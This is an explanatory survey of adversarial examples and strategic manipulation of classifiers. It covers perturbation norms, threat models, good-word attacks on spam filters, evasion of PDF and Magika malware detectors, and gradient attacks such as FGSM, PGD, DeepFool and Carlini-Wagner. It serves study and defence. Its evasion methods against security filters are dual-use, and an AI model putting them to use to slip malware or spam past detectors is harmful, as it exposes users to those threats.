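# Adversarial examples and strategic manipulation of machine learning classifiers with high-dimensional inputs

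## Classifiers, input dimension and two kinds of manipulation

A classifier is a function, learned from data, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, approve or refuse, or one of ten kinds of object in a photograph. People can manipulate its output by changing the input, without altering the classifier itself. An attacker may make a small, carefully chosen change to an input so that the classifier gets it wrong; the altered input is called an adversarial example. A person being classified, such as a loan applicant, may also work out how the classifier works and adjust the facts it uses to get a better result. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects behave this way. The two problems have largely separate literatures but share a good deal of mathematics.

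Suppose a lender's classifier uses two numbers, or features, about each applicant, annual income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. It approves applicants whose income minus debt is at least 30. The input dimension is the number of features, here two, so each applicant can be plotted as a point on a graph. The line where income minus debt equals 30 is the decision boundary, which separates approvals from refusals. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 14 scores 26, four short of approval.

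Images work the same way, but with far more numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection, have 150,528 numbers at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels. The input dimension matters because small changes add up. The refused applicant can close the gap of four by moving each of two numbers by two. If the lender added up a hundred features with equal weight, a change of 0.04 in each would be enough. A similar effect occurs with real images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to several resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the input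 dimension rose.

### Measuring a change

A perturbation is the change that someone adds to an input, and a norm measures its size. Most work uses one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single number. If the refused applicant's income rises by two and the debt falls by two, the change has an ℓ∞ size of 2 and an ℓ2 size of √(4 + 4), or about 2.83. A change of ε in each of d numbers has an ℓ2 size of ε√d.

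Researchers usually scale pixel values to between 0 and 1. Image files store 256 levels of brightness, so one step is 1/255. The perturbation budget is the largest perturbation an attacker may use, and the most common one on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, or about 3% of the range for each number. An attacker who moves all 3,072 numbers by that amount makes a change of ℓ2 length 8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74. By comparison, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the expected squared distance between two images of pure random noise as 512, a distance of roughly 22.6.

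The other usual limit for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ2 length of 0.5. Spread evenly, it allows a change of only about 2.3 brightness steps per number, and it is generally the weaker threat. But an attacker could also put the whole change into one number and move it by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Each limit allows changes that the other doesn't, so a robustness figure means little without its norm. It also means little without the input dimension. On ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ limit is only 4/255, yet it permits an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, because there are 49 times as many numbers to change.

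### Three definitions of an adversarial example

"The classifier gets it wrong" turns out to have more than one meaning. Write f for the classifier, c for the true class (for a photograph, what a careful person would say it shows), x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions then in use into three, according to what each compares f(x′) with:

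- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The answer has changed, whether or not it was right to begin with.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer for the altered input differs from the true class of the original.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the altered input itself.

All three definitions coincide if the classifier was right about the original and the change is too small to alter the truth, since f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are then the same class. Otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose the lender's rule were exactly right about who repays. Moving the refused applicant from 26 to 30 would still count as an adversarial example under the first two definitions, but not under the error-region definition, because someone with an income of 42 and debts of 12 would repay, and a perfect classifier has no error region.

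Diochnos and his co-authors also worked out a specific case. Each input is a random string of yes-or-no features, and the classifier and the true rule each answer yes only when every feature on its own list is a yes. If the classifier's list has twenty features and the true list has two, their formulas give an average of ten flips to change the prediction, but at most three to reach an error. Measuring prediction change would therefore make the classifier seem more than three times as robust as it is.

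Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for that reason. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that true labels for altered inputs are usually unavailable. Image benchmarks therefore keep the original label and count any other answer as an error, which is the corrupted-instance definition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the three definitions nearly equivalent in practice when classifiers are accurate and changes are small.

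Perturbations of size 8/255 sometimes change what people see in an image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and fooled it on 2,629. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label those altered images. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence, and 727 failed this test. In about two fifths of the failures, most of the people gave the same "wrong" label as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. The team estimated human accuracy on the whole attacked set at about 90%, assuming that people would have labelled the remaining 7,371 images correctly. Three team members are a small sample for that exact figure, but the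 result suggests that a perfect score on this benchmark is not a sensible target.

### Threat models

A claim that a classifier is robust can be tested only if it comes with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat a threat model as a condition for doing science, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim.

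An attacker may want any error (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong class (a targeted attack). The attacker may also want errors in only one direction. For example, a malware writer wants malicious programs to be classified as harmless, but has no use for harmless programs being classified as malicious.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the complete model, to black-box, where the attacker sees only the model's outputs or works on a substitute. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds a gray-box range between them, which includes attackers who know a network's design but not its learned parameters. Evaluators normally assume the white-box case, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that security must not depend on keeping the method secret. For the same reason, a good test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full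 knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider tests that assume less knowledge to be of very limited use.

Threat models usually limit the attacker's changes to a budget ε, measured in some norm. This limit is openly artificial, since a malware author can rewrite as much of a program as necessary, provided it still does its damage. Carlini's group makes a modest case for norm budgets, arguing that they are precise enough to study and that a classifier that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. A classifier that withstands tiny changes may still fail against realistic attackers.

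### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy, in the ideal sense, is the share for which it gives the right answer at every point within the budget. There are too many points to check one by one. With eight brightness steps allowed in either direction, each of the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph can take up to 17 values, so the photograph has up to about 10^3,780 permitted versions. Random sampling hardly helps, because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. By the calculation in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a system that fails one time in a billion has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random trials.

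So researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs that survive. A successful attack proves that an input was not robust. A failed attack proves nothing, because a better one may succeed tomorrow. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and further attacks can only lower it. (A lower bound needs a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the answer.)

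Robust accuracy measured with one attack can fall sharply under a stronger one. *RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public leaderboard of defended models, reports on a model whose developers had announced 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack, the leaderboard's fixed set of four attacks, reduced that to 18.50%, and another attack with thirty random restarts reduced it to 7.40%. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack. It scored 11% against their adaptive attack on a sample of 100 images. The first version of their study had a bug that let perturbations grow to ten times the permitted size. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if the attack stays within the budget, and the corrected study used a separate program to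 check the saved images.

Ordinary training gives almost no protection. Salvatore and colleagues measured a standard network at 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under the 8/255 budget. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, published between 2018 and 2024, that the leaderboard lists for the same budget. On average they reach 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust one reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, about 12 points above the defended average. Part of that gap comes from better network designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the defended models lose an average of 7.6 points.

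### Attackers and applicants

Robust accuracy counts every error as a success for the attacker, whereas an applicant wants only a favourable decision. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) sets out the usual model, in which a person's benefit is the value of the decision minus the cost of changing the features. The best response is the change that makes this difference largest. Suppose that each thousand-dollar change in income or debt has a cost of one unit for the refused applicant, so that reaching the boundary has a cost of four. The applicant will make the change if the loan is worth five, but not if it is worth three. Someone who already scores 35 has no reason to change anything, though an attacker might well want to push that safe customer into refusal.

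Strategic manipulation differs from adversarial examples in two further ways. An applicant's move may make the classifier more accurate, as when it gets a loan for a creditworthy person whom the lender would otherwise have refused. It may also change the applicant's actual ability to repay. Paying off a debt may alter both that ability and the feature the classifier uses, which is called improvement. Putting the debt in a cousin's name alters only the feature, which is called gaming.

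Even so, one formula can cover both kinds of opponent. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) give each person a number r that measures how much they prefer the positive class to the negative one. If r is 1 for everybody, the formula describes applicants. If r is positive for everyone whose true class is negative, and negative for everyone whose true class is positive, then everyone prefers to be misclassified, which is the attacker's problem. When preferences have size 1, nobody makes a change that costs more than 1, so this limit corresponds to the budget ε. Preferences can also be mixed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who could work from home often wanted to qualify for a test, while some low-paid workers without leave preferred not to, for fear of losing their income. The model has only two classes, though, and it assumes that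 changing an input never changes its true class, so it leaves out improvement.

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, extend the comparison to images with many classes. An adversarial attacker plays a zero-sum game against the classifier's designer and gains from every error. A strategic opponent gains only from certain errors, so the attacker is the worst case. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand attacks aimed at any error, and it was 45.5% accurate against such an attacker. The same network averaged 69.9% against opponents who wanted just one particular wrong class for each true class. On clean images it scored 79.8%, compared with 93.1% for an ordinarily trained network. Preparing for the worst case therefore lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points, partly to prevent errors that a given opponent might never have wanted. A designer can recover some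 of that accuracy by guessing which errors the opponent wants, but the guess may be wrong.

These two kinds of manipulation belong to one subject because in both the inputs depend on the classifier, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that inputs in use come from the same source as the training data, whichever model the designer picks. If the lender doubles the weight on debt, applicants near the new cutoff will reduce their debts first; if an engineer retrains an image network, the attacker computes new perturbations for it. The designer therefore has to judge a classifier by its accuracy on the inputs that people will produce once they know it, and accuracy on past inputs is a poor guide to that. Both literatures usually assume that people know the classifier fully, though Podimata acknowledges that real applicants seldom do.

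In all these cases, the model is already trained and people change only its inputs. NIST calls this class of attack evasion. Corrupting the training data beforehand is a different attack, called poisoning, which has its own methods and defences.

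## Spam, phishing and malware filters

Email spam was the first well-documented case of people changing inputs to beat a classifier. Early statistical filters worked well until spammers began to break up telltale words with punctuation and insert words common in ordinary mail. Research on both adversarial examples and strategic classification starts from the fact that spammers do this for money.

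### A spam score worked by hand

Naive Bayes, the most popular early filter, gives each word a weight equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If "pills" appears in 12% of spam and 0.6% of legitimate messages, it is 20 times as common in spam, and its weight is ln 20, or about 3.00. If "cheap" is five times as common in spam and "order" twice as common, their weights are 1.61 and 0.69. A message with all three words scores 5.30, and a filter with a threshold of 2 blocks it.

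The sender wants to keep those words because they sell the product. But suppose "meeting" is eight times as common in legitimate mail, which gives it a weight of −2.08, and "attached" is four times as common, with a weight of −1.39. Adding both words lowers the score to 1.83, so the message passes with its offer intact. Each word in the vocabulary is one input, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if absent, so the sender has crossed the decision boundary by changing two inputs. A real filter may have hundreds of thousands of inputs, many with negative weights.

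### Filtering as a game with costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. The spammer gains a fixed amount when a spam message gets through, loses some of it for every word changed, and chooses the best response to the filter. If the spammer can only add words, and each one reduces the gain equally, it adds the words with the most negative weights first.

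The designer then answers by changing one quantity in the filter, the probability that a spammer would send exactly the message x′. If A(x) is what the spammer makes of an original message x, that probability becomes

P(x′ arrives | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′.

A message that only just passes the filter thanks to a few words strongly associated with legitimate mail now looks suspicious, because many spam messages would end up in that form.

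Dalvi's group compared an ordinary spam filter with an adversary-aware one on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unmodified spam messages, but all 481 once the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each. Under the same attack, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 and the ordinary one missed 408. The adversary-aware filter blocked less legitimate mail because it was designed on the assumption that a rational spammer would disguise any obvious spam, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably genuine. This inference is risky in practice because some spammers don't bother to disguise their messages.

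The experiment also favoured the designer because each side knew the other's costs and the spammer assumed that the filter was still the ordinary one. When the two sides kept playing and the spammer could only add words, their strategies never stabilised. The filter stopped treating overused words as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer dropped them. They then became signs of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to using them.

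### Finding the good words

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how much spammers could learn by sending test messages to their own account. Their method starts with a legitimate message that passes the filter and removes its differences from the spammer's ideal message one at a time, as long as the message still passes. It then tries to replace pairs of the remaining differences with a single other one.

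Lowd and Meek proved that, when features are yes-or-no and all changes count equally, this method ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing message had fewer than half as many changes, its most helpful change would be worth more than the two least helpful changes in the current message combined. The method could still swap those two for that one, so it would not have stopped. The spammer doesn't need to reconstruct the filter to do this. Reconstruction is hard, since even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems.

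Researchers trained two spam filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used a maximum entropy model, which also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two classes directly. In the runs that found a starting point, the typical disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible, and the worst needed 50% more. When the spammer chose from a 23,000-word dictionary, the attack took a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy.

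A spammer can spread that expense over millions of messages by looking for a reusable list. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through:

| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word counts, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words that testing finds | 59 words, 3,083 tests | 20 words, 4,262 tests |
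| Best good words that testing finds | 29 words, 61,982 tests | 9 words, 68,987 tests |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. The method based on public word counts compared a word's frequency in sources such as news articles with its frequency in spam, much as naive Bayes does. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary testing. However, nine added words could defeat it, because it put larger weights on individual words.

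Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining effective against good-word attacks. The attacks got 63% to 99.9% of previously blocked spam through, depending on the filter and the word list. After retraining on attacked messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. But the test reused the same word lists, so it did not show what would happen when spammers searched for new ones.

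### Designing for the reply

Retraining repairs a filter after spammers have beaten it. In 2011 Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer proposed building the expected reply into training, with a model that economists call a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. Here the email provider leads by choosing the filter's weights w, and the spammer follows with the best response x*(w). The provider chooses w to minimise

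L(w, x*(w)),

where L is the provider's loss from misclassified mail after the spammer has reacted. A fixed filter instead minimises the loss on mail collected before anyone had seen w.

The earlier example shows the difference. Suppose the spammer will add at most two words. A provider who expects this could keep every word's weight at or above −1. The two added words then lower the spam message's score from 5.30 to only 3.30, and it stays blocked. But a pharmacist's note containing "pills", "order" and "meeting", which used to pass with a score of 1.61, now scores 2.69 and is blocked too. The provider, as leader, must weigh such losses against the spam stopped, and the best choice depends on how much the spammer is able to change the message.

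The spammer in a Stackelberg game responds to the filter actually in use, unlike the spammer in Dalvi's single round, so the designer's advantage doesn't depend on the spammer missing a change. The two players' goals also need not be directly opposed. A provider also cares about delivering legitimate mail, for example, while a spammer is indifferent to it. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) contrasts this approach with min-max methods, which assume directly opposed losses. Hardt and colleagues later used the Stackelberg order of play for applicants facing an admissions rule.

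### Gradients against malware detectors

Biggio and colleagues thought that real constraints on attackers were too complicated for the game models of the time, so they simulated attacks directly. They attacked a detector that identifies malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. The detector computes a score g(x), which is high for files that look malicious, and the attacker tries to make this score as low as possible while adding no more than a set number of keywords. To do this, the attacker repeatedly computes the gradient of g, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score.

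For a linear detector, the gradient is just the list of weights, so the method amounts to a good-word attack. The method was new because it also works on curved decision boundaries. The group trained detectors on 500 files, some malicious and some harmless, and set them to flag 0.5% of harmless files as malicious. Adding five to ten keywords to a malicious file almost always got it past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the target detector.

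The attack at first failed against neural networks because the score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the gradient gave no useful direction. This made the networks seem much more robust. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards the region where legitimate files are dense, the attack succeeded against the networks as well. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a later review, describes these experiments as the first to show that non-linear malware detectors could be evaded. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) notes that they also came before the discovery of adversarial examples in deep image networks.

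### Changes that keep the message or program working

An attacker can slightly alter any pixel in an image, but spammers and malware writers have less freedom. Spam must still name the product it sells, and overwriting the wrong byte stops a malware file from opening. Biggio's attacker could therefore only add keywords to a PDF, because removing an object tends to corrupt the file, while the format makes it easy to append new objects.

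These limits don't restrict the total size of a change, so a norm budget is a poor fit for malware. It rules out large harmless additions and allows tiny changes that would break the file. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that most common file formats have comments, labels or unused fields where an attacker can write freely.

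Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, exploited this freedom in 2019 against Cylance's antivirus product, which used machine learning to score programs. Its researchers noticed that the model was biased towards a popular video game, which SC Media attributed to Cylance's having whitelisted some of the game's files. They copied text strings from the game and appended them to malicious programs, which still ran as before. This was the good-word attack of fourteen years earlier, applied to program text instead of email. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they reported success with all of that May's ten most common malware programs and close to 90% of a sample of 384, after about a week's work, including the write-up. Cylance's own tests put the success rate at 50%, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software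 flaws. Even at the lower rate, an attacker needed little skill to try again.

### What attackers use in practice

The attackers in the Cylance case were researchers. There is less evidence about criminals, and most of it points to simple methods. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues worked with a security company whose classifier detects phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. They examined 100 pages that had confused the classifier and found no evidence of gradient-based adversarial examples. Microsoft's security testers, summarising the study in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), list cropping, masking parts of the page and stretching logos among the tricks used. The study could have missed rarer methods, because it covered only 100 pages from one company and subtle perturbations are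 harder to spot in a screenshot than stretched logos.

Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that computing an adversarial example takes fewer resources than building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common feature for defenders to detect. Attackers also tend to know little about the classifier. At Facebook, for example, it is one component of a larger system, and a spammer may never learn which component caused a post to be removed. Research, meanwhile, concentrated on computer vision, which was the subject of 63% of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021.

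Raff, Benaroch and Farris conclude that most real applications may have no immediate need for adversarially robust models, which are costly and less accurate than standard ones. In an earlier version, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), they argue that defenders can often contain the risk with measures outside machine learning.

The usual argument for defending against gradient-based attacks is that a more capable attacker may appear later, and that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. This alone gives a company little help in deciding how much to spend. A stronger argument is that using gradients is sometimes the easier method, and Nasr and colleagues, at Google and Google DeepMind, found such a case in Gmail. Running every specialised malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail used a small neural network,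 Magika, to identify each file's type and send the file to the right scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that it used in Gmail, so attackers could compute gradients on their own computers and use them to make Magika misidentify a malicious file. They would not need to fool the specialised scanners, because the file would never reach the one designed to catch it.

Magika read only 1,536 bytes of each file. Changing 13 bytes, without breaking the file, caused it to misclassify 90% of cases across seven common formats. As a proof of concept, the team sent a malicious PDF through Gmail between two of their own accounts. They also had to choose a file that popular virus scanners missed and remove its extension, so the network was only one of several obstacles. Retraining Magika and keeping the new parameters secret cut the success rate to 35% for ten changed bytes, but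 an attacker could reverse much of that drop by training several substitute models and fooling them all at once. The team's own defence, which Gmail has since adopted, limited a well-resourced attacker to a 20% success rate with 50 changed bytes. The team aimed to stop the network from being the weakest part of the system, which is easier than eliminating adversarial examples.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that watch network traffic for intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of criminals using gradients to evade such systems. It relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds a recent judgement but no new search. Its technical reasons are sound enough. Outsiders can't see the detector's parameters or query it freely, and they can't set the features of network traffic independently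 because the features depend on one another. For phishing, Yuan, Rado and colleagues show in *I can't recognize (yet)* that an attacker can defeat detectors that judge a page by its appearance by delaying when the page displays its content, which requires no gradient. Still, defenders mostly study the attacks they catch, and when an evasion succeeds, their own system has marked the file or page as harmless.

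## The panda image and how attacks are computed

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in deep image networks and described them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They were looking for the smallest change to a photograph that would make AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, give a wrong answer of their choice. They found a barely visible change that worked for every photograph they tried. In their best-known figure, AlexNet labels altered photographs of quite different objects "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness levels.

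The standard illustration came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed each input number by 0.007, up or down, following a pattern computed from the network, and GoogLeNet classified the result as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A change of 0.007 is about one brightness level on GoogLeNet's internal scale, and the two photographs look the same to a person.

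### The linear explanation

Szegedy's group had suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny, improbable pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed a simpler cause. Suppose a classifier computes a score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and answers "panda" when the score is positive. An attacker may change each of the n input numbers by at most ε. Changing the number xᵢ by ηᵢ moves the score by wᵢηᵢ, which is at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker can reach that maximum for every number at once, by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. (To lower the score, the attacker reverses all the signs.) The score then moves by

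ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where m is the average absolute weight. A larger image has a larger n, but the budget ε stays the same, so the attacker's total effect grows with the input dimension. For an image of 150,528 numbers and a budget of 0.007, the score can move by about 1,054 times m.

Random changes of the same size have far less effect. If a coin toss decides each sign and all the weights have the same size, most of the contributions cancel out. The total averages zero, with a standard deviation of εm√n, or about 2.7 times m in this example. The aligned change is √150,528, or about 388, times that standard deviation. If the weights instead follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio falls to about 310.

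This gap explains why testing a classifier with random noise reveals so little about its vulnerability to adversarial changes. Szegedy's group measured the gap on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

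The derivation extends to other norms, and *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, gives the general version. Under an ℓ2 budget, for example, the best perturbation is proportional to the weights and changes the score by ε times their ℓ2 norm.

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that most deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. To test the argument, the team changed an image of a digit steadily along one attack direction and measured the network's scores. The scores changed linearly over long stretches, and the wrong answers filled a broad, continuous range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They also tried an RBF network, a strongly curved model that responds only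 near examples it has learned. Attacks still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the network's average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. Such models generalise poorly, so they weren't a practical replacement.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

An attacker with full access to a network can use a gradient in place of the weights in this argument. Let J(x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training reduces. It is large when the network's output for the input x disagrees with the label y. The gradient ∇J lists how fast the loss changes with each input number. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass.

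The fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon, treats the loss as linear and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method is designed to increase the loss as much as possible within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label replaces the true label y with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised a linear classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a neural network's to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. That budget is a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits because the original images are almost pure black and white.

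A single gradient step is a crude way to attack a curved function, because the gradient describes the loss near the original image and a long step goes beyond that region. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives ImageNet error rates of about 63% to 69% under this attack for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. On a linear classifier, a budget sixteen times larger should have raised the error rate much more.

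Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves every number outside the permitted range to the nearest value that is within ε of the original and within the valid brightness range. The attacker usually runs the attack several times, each from a different random point within the budget. PGD has the same aim as the fast gradient sign method, but twenty steps from each of ten starting points take 200 times as much computation.

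Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and made PGD the basis of their training method. The conjecture depends on the gradients being informative, and in Biggio's malware experiments with neural networks they often were not. AutoAttack therefore combines refined versions of PGD with other kinds of attack.

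### Attacks that look for the smallest change

DeepFool reverses the problem. Instead of fixing a budget and increasing the loss, it looks for the shortest perturbation, in the ℓ2 norm, that changes the answer. For a linear classifier with two classes, the solution is exact:

r = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 length of the weights. The lender's refused applicant was four short of approval, with weights of 1 on income and −1 on debt. The formula gives 4/2 × (1, −1), so income should rise by two and debt should fall by two, as in the earlier example.

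*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended this to networks. The method treats the network as linear around the current image, moves the image to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. With several classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class as the difference in score divided by the length of the difference in gradients, and moves the image toward the nearest. It multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to make sure the image crosses the boundary. Fewer than three rounds are usually enough, although each one needs a gradient for every class considered.

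The next table compares DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and the original 2013 search. It gives each method's average perturbation length as a share of the image's length, and its computing time per image on 2015 hardware.

| Network | Fast gradient sign | DeepFool | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 12%, 0.18 s | 2.3%, 1.1 s | 2.4%, over 50 s |
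| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 4.7%, 0.08 s | 0.19%, 0.8 s | not measured |

The table compares perturbations by length, which puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage because it limits only the largest single change. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors compared both attacks by that largest change (the ℓ∞ norm) on the same CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations were a third the size of the fast gradient sign method's, compared with about a fifth in the table.

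Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also looked for small perturbations, but spent far more computation on each image. For a chosen wrong class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ),

where δ is the perturbation and

g(x′) = max(the highest score of any class other than t − the score of t, −κ).

The function g is positive as long as another class outscores t. If κ is zero, g stops falling once t ties with the highest-scoring other class. With a larger κ, g keeps falling until t leads by κ. The constant c sets the weight given to success relative to the size of the change, and the attack searches for the smallest c that works. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner expressed it as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which stays in that range for any v, and searched over v instead.

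Szegedy's group had minimised a similar sum, with the ordinary training loss in place of g. Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of g and found that the worst gave perturbations about three times as large as the best. The training loss did badly because it is almost flat around an image that the network classifies confidently. In their tests, its gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial one. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large near the end, and changed the image more than necessary. Raw class scores change much more evenly, so a single value of c works throughout the search.

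Carlini and Wagner's attack tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations per image. Fewer steps would usually have worked nearly as well, since 1,000 steps came within 5% of the best result in 92% of cases. The attack succeeded on every image, even on networks with a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On ImageNet, it could make a network misclassify images by changing only the last bit of each pixel.

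### RisingAttacK: choosing the whole ranking

Recent attacks can target more than one wrong label. Some systems use a classifier's ranked list of likely classes, so an attacker may want to control the whole list, for example making it "car, tree, table" for a photograph of a dog. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) introduced RisingAttacK, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that puts up to 30 chosen classes at the top of the list in a chosen order.

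Each round of RisingAttacK starts from the Jacobian, a table with one row for each class score and one column for each input number. Each row is the gradient of that score. Treating the network as linear turns each requirement that one class outscore another into a simple inequality in the perturbation. The attack condenses the 1,000 class scores to about six per target, then uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the directions in image space that affect the ranking and sort them by the strength of their effect. A change at right angles to all of these directions would lengthen the perturbation without affecting the linearised ranking, so the best perturbation must be a combination of them. This reduces a problem with 150,528 unknowns to one with at most 180. The attack solves the smaller problem, applies the change, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats,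 for 30 or 60 rounds.

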